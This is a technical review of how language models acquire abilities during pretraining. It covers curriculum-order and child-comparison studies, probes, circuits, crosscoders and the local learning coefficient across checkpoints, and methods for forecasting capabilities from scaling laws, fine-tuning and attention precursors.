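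*MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 44 mathematical skills from the Common Core, the curriculum that most American states use from kindergarten onward. A program generated each problem in symbols and computed its answer. GPT-4 then turned it into a word problem and translated that back into symbols, and the team kept the problem only if the answer was the same. In a manual check of 215 problems that passed this filter, 210 were faithful to the original.

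The team ran the test on checkpoints of Pythia 12B. In a 2025 version of the work, Mishra and colleagues report that the order in which models learn these skills correlates with the order in the curriculum. The training data were shuffled, so the model can't have picked up this order from the sequence in which it saw the data, as a pupil does from lessons.

Difficulty could again explain much of this. Across the finished models in the 2024 study, average accuracy was 87% on kindergarten skills and 38% on eighth-grade ones. Curricula put easy skills first, and later skills usually require more steps, each of which can go wrong. Grade level doesn't match difficulty perfectly, either, since the finished models were more accurate on sixth-grade skills (78%) than on fourth-grade (70%) or fifth-grade ones (59%).

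### How far the comparison with children goes

Children and language models both tend to learn easy things before hard ones without anyone arranging the order. Some finer details of their learning also match. Chang and colleagues found that models, like young children, were slower to learn words that appear in many different contexts, though the effect in the models was tiny. For older children and adults, a variety of contexts makes words easier to learn.

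Language models begin by repeating "the", while children's first words are mostly names for people and things. According to *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), humans and animals almost always benefit when a teacher orders the material, but ordering it for neural networks has had mixed results.

Children and models differ most in how much language they need. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) cites estimates that children process sentences much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. Olmo 3's pretraining used over 100,000 times as many tokens. Models trained on as little text as a child hears still learn a good deal of grammar. The best model in that analysis chose the grammatical sentence in 81% of BLiMP pairs after training on 10 million words. But GPT-2 models trained on up to 100 million words were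 barely above chance at forming questions, which involves knowing, for example, which "is" moves to the front in "The boy who is tall is smiling". *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) puts 100 million words at about what an English-speaking child hears by age 12.

Most of these small models come from BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on no more words than a child might hear. Unlike children, the models have the advantage of being able to go over the same text repeatedly, so the rules in Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, limit the total number of words a model may process, counting repeats, to ten times the size of the standard corpus. Children also see what people are talking about and get replies when they speak, but giving models images or a teacher to interact with has not yet produced better results than the best text-only methods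 in the competition.

BabyLM now requires entrants to submit checkpoints so that researchers can compare the models' progress with children's. Entrants must submit one every million words up to 10 million, then every 10 million words up to 100 million. At the 50-million-word checkpoint, a model training on the full 100-million-word corpus is halfway through its first pass and has processed about as many words as a five-year-old has heard.

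## Tracking changes inside the model

Two checkpoints can give the same answers on a test but reach them in different ways. One may have memorized that 17 + 25 is 42 while the other adds the digits, and both would get full marks on a test made of sums from the training data. A mechanism can also form before it changes any answer. In grokking, a small network trained on arithmetic memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to solve new ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on neural network internals, describes how Nanda and colleagues worked out the method such a network ends up using and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints. They found that the method had been forming gradually while accuracy on new problems was still near chance. Language models train on far more data and repeat much less of it, so the details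 may not apply to them.

### Probes

For each token, every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from them. To follow a property through training, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Collect sentences that have the property and sentences that don't.
2. Run them through a checkpoint and save the activations of one layer.
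3. Train the classifier on some of the sentences and test it on the rest.
4. Repeat this for every layer and checkpoint, with a new classifier each time.

Most probes are linear. They compute p = logistic(w · h + b), where h is the activations and the probe learns w and b. High accuracy means a weighted sum of the activations is enough to pick out the property.

Probe accuracy often levels off early in training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained probes on 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B to tell sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". To see whether anything changed after accuracy stopped rising, the study added random noise to the activations and measured how much noise was needed to push accuracy below 60%. The table gives averages over the model's 16 layers.

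| Step | Probe accuracy | Noise needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73% | 9.1 |
| 4,000 | 94% | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 18.4 |
| 20,000 | 95% | 10.6 |
| 36,000 | 95% | 4.7 |

The model seems to become more fragile while accuracy stays flat, mostly because the size of its activations changes. A fixed amount of noise does more damage when activations are small. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to the same typical size at every checkpoint, the noise needed to do damage hardly changed, going from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. The paper still recommends unscaled noise for comparing checkpoints at a single layer, on the grounds that the scale is fixed there. Its own results suggest that the scale changes within a layer too, because the unscaled figure fell in early, middle and late layers.

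A probe can also learn to recognize particular words instead of the property. Reblitz-Richardson compared four sets of sentences and measured how well a classifier could do on each from the words alone, without the language model.

| What the probe has to detect | Accuracy from words alone | Step at which the probe reaches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 86% | 1,000 |
| Positive or negative adjectives | 80% | 2,000 |
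| Moral meaning that depends on context | 63% | 5,000 |
| Grammatical errors | 59% | 6,000 |

The two orders match exactly, so the dates may only reflect how well the words alone predict the label. A better test is to train the probe on some kinds of sentence and test it on another. The third set includes pairs in which someone lies to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. In the finished model, probes trained on three of the set's four sentence types scored 85% on the fourth, which shares almost no key words with the others, while the word-only classifier scored 60%. This rules out memorized words as the explanation, though the probe might still rely on "protect" and "innocent" being generally more pleasant words than "humiliate" and "guilty".

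A probe can recover some information from a model before any training. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran Pythia 1B on strings of nested brackets. A probe on an early layer of the untrained model could already predict how many brackets were open (R² = 0.86). Predictions of the distance to the most recent unclosed bracket improved from an R² of 0.03 to 0.68 during training, so the model learned to represent that distance. A probe curve should therefore always include step 0. Even a rising curve is evidence only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

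### Circuits

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one computation. The best-known example involves induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a text mentions the unfamiliar name "Orla Venn" and later contains "Orla" again, with each word a single token, induction heads help the model predict "Venn" next.

1. At "Venn", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and adds the information that "Orla" came before.
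2. At the second "Orla", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position that followed "Orla". It finds "Venn" and raises that token's probability.

Olsson and colleagues (2022) followed these heads through training. Barez and colleagues report that in the models they studied, the heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. To measure how much a model benefited from earlier text, Olsson and colleagues used:

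in-context learning score = loss on the 500th token − loss on the 50th token

The score improved sharply in the same window, while the average loss showed only a small bump. In later controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues, many heads became induction heads gradually, and their combined effect produced the jump. A sharp change in the score can therefore occur without any single head changing abruptly.

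Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, asked whether a circuit stays the same once it has formed. They searched for circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B weights, at all 154 checkpoints. One task was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The search worked as follows:

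1. Run the sentence and an altered version, in which Mary gives the drink and the answer is "John".
2. For each connection between components, estimate how much the answer would change if the connection carried its value from the altered sentence.
3. Keep the most important connections, and find the smallest set that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance when all the others carry altered values.

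The heads in a circuit kept changing. In Pythia 160M, one head started copying the correct name to the end of the sentence after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as "11, 12", lost that role late in training, just as a third head got better at it. Performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

To find out whether the method had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the finished 160M model solved the name task. Some heads detect which name is repeated, others steer attention away from it, and a final group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. At each checkpoint after the circuit had formed, they measured how much of the effect at each step passed through heads of the expected type. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final group. It stayed steady through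 training and was also high in larger models, which showed that the method stayed the same even though different heads were carrying it out.

This test could miss a second method, because the team selected heads at each checkpoint that performed the expected roles, and a share of 50% or 70% leaves room for other routes to the answer. The tasks were also simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder ones may allow more varied solutions. According to Barez and colleagues, later work by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that some induction heads do change function, turning into heads that carry a summary of the task shown by a prompt's examples. A circuit diagram from one checkpoint may therefore be wrong about the same heads at another.

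### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Circuit searches need a task chosen in advance. Another approach splits activations into features, which are directions that often correspond to something recognizable, such as plural nouns. A program learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each token's activations from a few of them. If researchers fit a separate dictionary to each checkpoint, feature 512 in one has no particular relation to feature 512 in the next.

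A crosscoder solves this by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints together. For each token, it computes a single strength f for every feature, shared across checkpoints, but it gives each feature i its own direction d at each checkpoint t:

activations at checkpoint t ≈ constant + Σ fᵢ × dᵢ(t)

Training penalizes the size of each feature's contribution at each checkpoint, so the length of a feature's direction shrinks toward zero at checkpoints where the feature isn't needed. Suppose feature 512 responds to plural nouns, and the length of its direction is 0.02 at step 500, 0.4 at step 2,000 and 1.0 at step 20,000. Then the feature formed mostly after step 500, and it kept the number 512 throughout.

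In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and 6.9B. Some features existed in the untrained models and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. At about the same point, feature directions turned to nearly right angles from their earlier ones. By then, the models had learned word frequencies and common word pairs, so Ge and colleagues divide training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 across 100 sampled features whose complexity another language model had rated.

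They also tested whether the features affected the model's output. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", removing a few dozen features from Pythia 160M disrupted its choice of verb, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. The most influential features changed during training, much as the most influential heads did in the name task.

A feature may not appear at the same time as the mechanism behind it. In the 6.9B model, features linked to induction appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, at least 21 billion tokens into training. Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in smaller Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens. One possible explanation is that the general copying mechanism forms early and features for particular kinds of repeated text form later.

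Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared three checkpoints at a time and measured where each feature mattered for a task:

share at checkpoint t = |effect at t| / sum of |effects| at all three checkpoints

The effect is an estimate of how much removing the feature would hurt the model's preference for the correct verb. In Pythia 1B, accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion and then leveled off, but the features behind it kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, the important features included detectors for word fragments such as "-ans". At 4 billion, one important feature responded to plural nouns for people. Its share was 0.02 at 1 billion tokens, 0.68 at 4 billion and 0.30 at 286 billion. Other grammatical features mattered mainly at the last checkpoint. In BLOOM, features for single languages gradually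 gave way to features shared by several, although Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

The choice of checkpoints affects these results. A feature that seems specific to 4 billion tokens could have been important from 2 billion to 200 billion, since no other checkpoint in that range was tested. Bayazit and colleagues also estimated effects from gradients, so removing a feature might not have the estimated effect, and they labeled the features by hand. Ge and colleagues occasionally saw crosscoders split one concept into several features. If one of those features covered the early checkpoints and another covered the late ones, the second would seem to have replaced the first.

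### The weights that turn activations into words

To predict the next token, a model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product h · w, where h is the model's final activations and w is that token's row of output weights. Training changes both, so when the model starts to prefer "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", either the activations or the output weights may have improved.

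He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted a single dictionary to the output weights of every token at 32 checkpoints. In three Pythia models, these weights reorganized most between about steps 512 and 1,600, around 1% of the way through training. At step 512, a probe on Pythia 6.9B's activations distinguished singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Using output weights from other intermediate checkpoints did no better.

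A behavioral test would date this ability later than a probe would, but the earlier date is not necessarily right. The activations contained the subject's number, which the model needs to choose the verb, but that doesn't mean the model could already choose it. Results from swapping in later output weights are also hard to interpret. For Pythia 1B at step 1,000, using the final output weights raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy was only 57% when the team first rotated the final weights to align as closely as possible with the step-1,000 weights.

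The training experiment is more convincing. He and colleagues trained three 31-million-weight models that differed only in the learning rate of their output weights. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the number of steps before features in the output weights peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. The models' predictions also caught up with the probes sooner. After 0.27 billion tokens, the model with the highest rate had a loss 1.20 lower than the middle one's, but by the end of training all three losses were within 0.06. A training method can therefore look much better on early checkpoints just because the output weights learn faster. However, each setting had only one run, and output weights made up 42% of these models, compared with about 10% of Pythia 1B.

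### The local learning coefficient

The methods above look for particular information or components. The local learning coefficient instead measures how tightly the data constrain a model's weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same predictions. Take all the weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of the trained model's. As ε shrinks, so does their volume:

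volume ≈ constant × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (The full formula also has a logarithmic factor.) Two models, each with only two weights, u and v, show what λ measures. Both have their lowest loss at u = v = 0.

| Extra loss | Settings within ε | λ | Area when ε is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | a disc | 1 | 100 times smaller |
| (u + v)² | a strip | 1/2 | 10 times smaller |

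In the second model, raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing, so the data constrain only one direction. A direction adds 1/2 to λ if the loss rises with the square of the distance moved, 1/4 if it rises with the fourth power, and nothing if the loss stays constant. A higher λ therefore means a more complex solution.

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a model with millions of weights. Researchers instead draw random weight settings near the trained ones, favoring those with low loss, and calculate:

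estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the draws − loss of the trained model)

Here n is the number of data points, and β controls how strongly the draws favor low loss.

Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked the estimate in a two-layer language model and used its turning points to divide training into five stages. In the first stage the model learned which tokens tend to follow each other, and in the second it learned longer common phrases. In the third it developed heads that attend to the previous token, and in the fourth it developed induction heads, which depend on those previous-token heads. No obvious new structure appeared in the fifth.

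The main objection is that researchers have mostly matched such turning points to events in hindsight. With several turning points and a long list of things a model might be learning, some will probably match by chance. Barez and colleagues call the evidence "largely retrospective" and note that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition. However, by estimating the coefficient separately for each head of a small model, Wang and colleagues found a previously unknown circuit for common phrases whose words need not be next to each other.

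Ji and colleagues tested the idea on a larger model, Pythia 1B. They used interventions to find which components help the model close brackets in the right order, and identified 26 out of 144. Removing the information about open brackets from the components that store it cut accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing random information of the same size had almost no effect. They then compared each component's importance with the geometry of its weights at all 154 checkpoints.

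A simple measure of how much small random changes to a component's weights alter the predictions did rise and fall with the component's importance. The median correlation between changes in the two was 0.51. But it was still 0.50 when each component's own importance was replaced with the typical importance of all the components, so most of the match came from a trend across the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to each component. Its changes had a correlation of 0.47 with importance outside the bracket circuit but only 0.09 within it. The circuit's components seem to have become more important mainly because their effects grew stronger in directions that were already constrained.

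At the final checkpoint, estimates of λ ranked the components roughly in order of importance on artificial bracket strings (correlation 0.64), but much less so on natural text with brackets (0.16). Ji and colleagues also found that the standard way of drawing random settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. Earlier estimates for models this large may therefore not have been local.

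### Timing and interventions

Internal changes and new abilities often appear together, but in Pythia this is weak evidence that they are connected, because many things change at about the same time. Around step 1,000, features start to form, the output weights reorganize, induction heads appear and benchmark scores begin to rise. The learning rate peaks at step 1,430. There are only three public checkpoints from step 512 to step 2,000, so almost any two of these events would seem to happen at the same time.

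Removing a component from a finished model is better evidence, but it only tests whether the model needs that component at that checkpoint. Other components may also compensate for the one removed. When Ji and colleagues removed all eight attention heads in Pythia 1B's first layer together, the effect was far larger than the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. Moving a component to an earlier checkpoint, as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention patterns, tests whether that component was what the earlier model lacked.

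To test whether a mechanism causes an ability to develop, researchers have to change the mechanism during training. Olsson and colleagues built information about the previous token directly into the attention calculation, so that induction no longer needed two layers. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned it sooner. Chen and colleagues instead suppressed attention between grammatically related words in models that fill in missing words. This delayed the grammatical ability that normally develops after that attention pattern.

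These experiments can have side effects. Giving every head information about the previous token may help with more than induction, and a higher learning rate for the output weights also changes the activations. A stronger design would add a control that alters the model just as much without helping the suspected mechanism, and would run both the intervention and the control with several seeds.

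## Predicting later capabilities from earlier checkpoints

A model that scores 25% on a four-option test at every checkpoint may be about to improve or may never improve, and a forecaster can't tell which from the scores alone. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* reconstructs a task's learning curve from related tasks, but this requires a checkpoint that can already do the task. Forecasters instead look for a second measurement that changes while the score is flat, such as the loss on the correct answers, the score after some fine-tuning, or the strength of an attention pattern that the ability depends on.

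### From compute to loss to accuracy

The most common method predicts loss first and then converts it to accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used two formulas:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

accuracy = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(k(loss − L₀)))

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the loss is measured in bits per byte on the correct answers. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. In the second formula, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between its lowest and highest values, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises as the loss falls.

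For an invented four-option test, let A = 0.2, B = 0.8, α = β = 0.3, E = 0.5 and k = 10, with N and D in billions. The last two columns give the predicted accuracy for two values of L₀.

| Weights | Tokens | Loss | Accuracy if L₀ = 0.70 | Accuracy if L₀ = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2B | 4B | 1.35 | 25.1% | 25.0% |
| 1B | 100B | 0.90 | 33.9% | 28.5% |
| 7B | 4,000B | 0.68 | 66.6% | 48.6% |

A team that tested only the smallest model could not tell the two curves apart, although they differ by 18 points for the 7B model. The team can use the loss formula to predict how far the loss will fall, but not the loss at which accuracy will start to rise. To predict that, it needs some models whose accuracy is already above chance. Errors also add up across the two steps. With L₀ = 0.70, an error of 0.02 in the 7B model's predicted loss shifts its predicted accuracy by nearly 4 points.

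Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, one for each combination of four sizes (190M to 1.3B weights) and four amounts of data. They used these models to predict the accuracy of OLMo 2 7B and 13B at the end of their main training stage. The small models together used less than 1% of the two targets' compute. The 7B model used about 80 times as much compute as the largest small run, and the 13B model about 200 times as much. All scores came from text ranking, because models this small can't answer multiple-choice questions by letter.

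The predictions were within 2 points on four of the eight tasks (MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa). The average error across all eight was about 4 points. The error in predicted accuracy tended to be larger on noisier tasks, with noise measured by how much a task's loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of a 1B model (r = 0.82). Bhagia and colleagues had already left BoolQ and Winogrande out of the eight because they were noisy.

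Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict accuracy directly from compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

C is the training compute, and Q is accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. If α were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, a model at Q = 10% would reach 23% with ten times the compute and 40% with a hundred times. The Apple team fitted this law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. When they compared methods, the direct law was off by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. In a separate table covering twelve benchmarks, the direct law's average error was 2.0 points, and its largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

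Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting accuracy in one step, with an average error of over 30 points. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Apple result, since they used a different formula and predicted much further ahead. The direct law also can't predict when an ability will first appear. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and they warn that forecasts for a task are unreliable below a certain amount of compute.

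### How often task scores follow a trend

Successful forecasts are usually for selected tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

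They also found that a trend can depend on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the web corpus RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4, another web corpus, when loss was measured on C4. The order reversed when loss was measured on computer code. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models, prompts and numbers of answer options.

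Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so their 39% figure is not the success rate of the two-step method. They also classed S-shaped curves as irregular, although Bhagia and colleagues' second formula is designed to fit them, and they used loss on general text rather than on each task's answers. Even so, neither formula would work for a score that gets worse with scale or has no trend, and a team can't know in advance whether its task's score will follow a predictable curve.

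Some of this irregularity should matter less within a single training run. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this literature and highlights a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have similar capabilities, even with different architectures or tokenizers. This extends what Du and colleagues found for models of different sizes. It also implies that a forecast made during general pretraining may fail when developers switch to a new data mixture.

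*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicted that a model would score 0.384 on CORE, an average over many tasks, and the model scored 0.387. The team fitted a separate curve for each task to predict accuracy from the loss on that task's answers, then averaged the predicted scores. Averaging helps because errors on different tasks partly cancel out. However, the curves appear to use measurements from the same comparison, so this was probably an easier test than predicting the score of a model nobody had measured.

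Replacing average loss with a measure more specific to the task can also improve a forecast. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel and colleagues ran Olmo 3 7B on solutions written by stronger models and computed 80 scores from its next-token probabilities, such as how often the solution's next token was among the five the model rated most likely. For each benchmark, they picked the score whose early trend best predicted its own later values. They then used checkpoints up to step 80,000 to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training.

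The new method's average error over ten multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. But it was the most accurate on only five of the ten. On OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. Each error comes from a single final checkpoint of a single run, so chance could explain much of the variation between benchmarks. On harder reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues extrapolated only their own scores, not accuracy, so the method's accuracy forecasts remain untested on the tests where they would be most useful.

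*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small network trained to predict later accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and the accuracies so far. The usual S-shaped curve relies on average loss, which the paper argues may not contain enough information to predict every task.

### Fine-tuning as an early signal

A model that performs at chance when prompted may do better after fine-tuning on the task. Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine used this to forecast abilities in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear at an earlier checkpoint, and that more fine-tuning data moves it earlier still. They measured this shift for several amounts of data, then extrapolated to the point where the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

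The bent line that they fitted to accuracy, plotted against pretraining loss, has this formula:

accuracy = slope × max(E − loss, 0) + floor

E is the bend, the loss below which accuracy starts to rise. They then modeled how the bend moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

For example, take the invented values k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.70. The bend comes at a loss of 2.15 with 8,000 examples, 2.08 with 2,000, and 2.01 with 500. A checkpoint with a loss of 1.95 has passed all three bends but can still be at chance when prompted. A prompt with five worked examples counts as D = 5, so the ability should appear once pretraining brings the loss down to 1.78.

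The full procedure was:

1. Take checkpoints from one pretraining run, all of them at or near chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on random subsets of the task's training data, down to a few hundred examples.
3. Fit both formulas to all the results together.
4. Set D to the number of examples in the prompt and read off the predicted bend.
5. Draw many parameter settings that fit the data about equally well, to get a range for the prediction.

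Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open model family. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the 3B model and used the 7B and 13B models, which do learn the tasks, to find the true bend. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. On all four, the prediction was within their tolerance of 0.1 in loss. (Three of the 3B checkpoints had technically passed the bend on GSM8K, but they scored below 3%.)

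To see how early they could have made the prediction, they removed the most advanced 3B checkpoints and fitted the formulas again.

| Task | Compute at which the ability appeared, relative to the last checkpoint needed |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

With fewer checkpoints than this, the predictions fell outside the tolerance, some by a wide margin. On GSM8K, one failed prediction fell between two successful ones, and the figure of 3.9 is measured from the earlier success. By comparison, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on coding problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute, but those models could already solve some of the problems.

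The tolerance of 0.1 in loss also allows a large error in model size. The team fine-tuned three LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which even the 70B model solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 lower than the 70B model's, which they estimated would take a model with 325B weights (range 250B to 500B). If a drop of 0.15 takes a model more than four times as large, an error of 0.1 could correspond to a doubling in size or more. Nobody can check the APPS forecast, because that requires a larger model trained on LLaMA 2's data.

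The method correctly predicted which of two OpenLLaMA versions, trained on different data, would improve on MMLU first. A team could use it this way to compare datasets without training a large model on each.

It isn't clear why fine-tuning moves the bend. It may speed up a change that pretraining would have made anyway, or it may bring out something the model has already learned. Marosi and Antal's chess models needed far less specific training when they were more advanced in general, which fits either explanation. The distinction matters for tasks that combine many skills, such as long jobs for an AI agent. A few hundred examples might not be enough to teach such a combination, so fine-tuning could give no early signal of an ability that further pretraining would eventually produce.

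### Dating copying from an earlier attention pattern

If an ability depends on a mechanism that forms earlier, the mechanism can give advance warning of the ability. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, depend on heads that attend to the previous token. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) measured both types in early checkpoints and dated each type to the step when its strongest head reached a score of 0.5. In five Pythia models, the step for induction heads was about 1.24 times the step for previous-token heads. If previous-token heads form at step 800, for example, induction heads should form at about step 990.

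Dong fixed this ratio and applied it to six other Pythia models. All six predictions were within 25% of the measured date, with a median error of 5%. The ratio in OLMo-1B, a model from a different developer, was 1.244. As a check, Dong repeated the forecast with 200 randomly chosen heads. This gave an error of 42.5%, compared with 8.7% for the previous-token head in the same test.

The theory behind the ratio treats the formation of a circuit as a rare event in which all its missing parts have to line up at once, like atoms forming the first seed of a crystal. Each missing part multiplies the expected wait by a constant factor:

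wait for K parts / wait for one part = e^(β(K − 1))

An induction circuit has two parts, so a ratio of 1.24 gives β ≈ 0.22. The form of this equation comes from the theory, but Dong had to estimate β from the data. The derivation also depends on an assumption about the randomness of training that nobody has proved for transformers.

The six successes are weaker evidence than they appear. Five of the models are versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, so they are closely related to the models used to calculate the ratio. In Howe's five Pythia models, too, copying always jumped between steps 512 and 1,000. Predicting the same step for every model, without looking at the attention heads, might therefore have worked about as well.

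The ratio may also depend partly on how the curves were interpolated between checkpoints. In Howe's measurements, the previous-token score was typically about 0.37 at step 512, still below Dong's threshold. If Dong's measurements were similar, both arrivals fell between that checkpoint and the next. The forecast would then have come too late, because the models could already copy by the next checkpoint. Dong's second forecast avoids this problem by using only the attention score at step 512, when the models couldn't yet copy. It was also within 25% for all six models, with a median error of 12.8%.

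These advance predictions concern only copying, though the theory covers more. The experiments as a whole used two model families with at most 1.4B weights, and Dong notes that they include no predictions for benchmark suites. A forecast based on a precursor could also fail if the developers later changed the data mixture. When Dong continued training a 70M model on text mixed with repeated passages, none of the 12 runs with up to 26% repetition learned to copy, while four of five did at 28%.

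### Whether random timing rules out a forecast

Baherwani and colleagues found that models learned to copy at different points in training even when the runs differed only in their seed. Dong presents the Pythia forecasts as a counterexample, but the two findings are compatible. The seed could determine when the precursor forms, which nobody can predict before training, and its timing could then determine when the ability appears. Testing this requires many runs with the same settings, which Dong's six models do not provide.

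Howe trained 30 small two-layer models on an artificial language, varying only the seed. The order in which the runs formed a previous-token head was almost the same as the order in which they learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977). The head formed a median of 975 steps before copying, when about 15% of the training steps leading up to copying remained. Howe used half of the runs to set the width of a forecast interval at 300 steps, and copying appeared within the predicted interval in all 15 of the other runs. Across all 30 runs, the step at which copying appeared varied over a range of 1,750 steps, so the precursor narrowed the range considerably.

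The forecast then succeeded in 10 of 10 new runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But when Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between precursor and ability grew by a factor of 2.3, so adding a fixed number of steps no longer predicted when the ability would appear. Multiplying the precursor's step by a constant worked better. Over 80 runs with various settings, the precursor typically appeared at 84% of the step at which the ability appeared, which gives a multiplier of 1.19. This rule worked in all five runs at a new learning rate. The multiplier is close to Dong's 1.24, although the two studies used different thresholds and very different models.

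So forecasts are possible despite random timing, at least for copying in tiny models. But the randomness limits how early they can come, and a warning that appears 84% of the way through leaves little time to act. For most abilities of practical interest, such as writing working programs, researchers don't know of a precursor to measure.

### Testing a forecast fairly

The methods need different things and have passed tests of very different difficulty.

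| Method | What it needs | How far ahead | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to loss to accuracy (Bhagia and colleagues) | Small models trained on the same data, some above chance | About 80 and 200 times the compute | Two larger models, eight tasks |
| Compute to accuracy (Krajewski and colleagues) | Many runs at least 5 points above chance | Up to 6.7 times the compute | Larger models, twelve benchmarks |
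| Scores on written solutions (Patel and colleagues) | Early checkpoints and good solutions | 18 times the steps | The end of one run, ten benchmarks |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Checkpoints at chance and training examples | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Larger models, four tasks |
| Attention precursor (Dong) | A known precursor | About 1.24 times the steps | Six related models, one ability |

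Forecasters can easily make a method look better than it is by choosing its details after seeing the results. Bhagia and colleagues' main method had a relative error of 17% on ARC-Challenge for the 7B model. Using loss on general web text instead of loss on the answers cut the error to 1.4%, but made the MMLU forecast worse. Picking the better version for each task afterwards would give a low average error that nobody could have achieved in advance. Dong's median error ranged from 4.4% to 13.0% depending on the threshold and the method of interpolation. Forecasters should therefore record the threshold, the formula and the rule for success before anyone tests the later checkpoints, as Howe did with time-stamped files.

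The test should also use runs that played no part in developing the method. Neighboring checkpoints in a run share most of their weights, so predicting one from another is too easy. Predicting the end of a run from its beginning is a real forecast, but one run can't show how often the method works. A few separate runs still leave a lot of uncertainty. If six independent forecasts all succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence.

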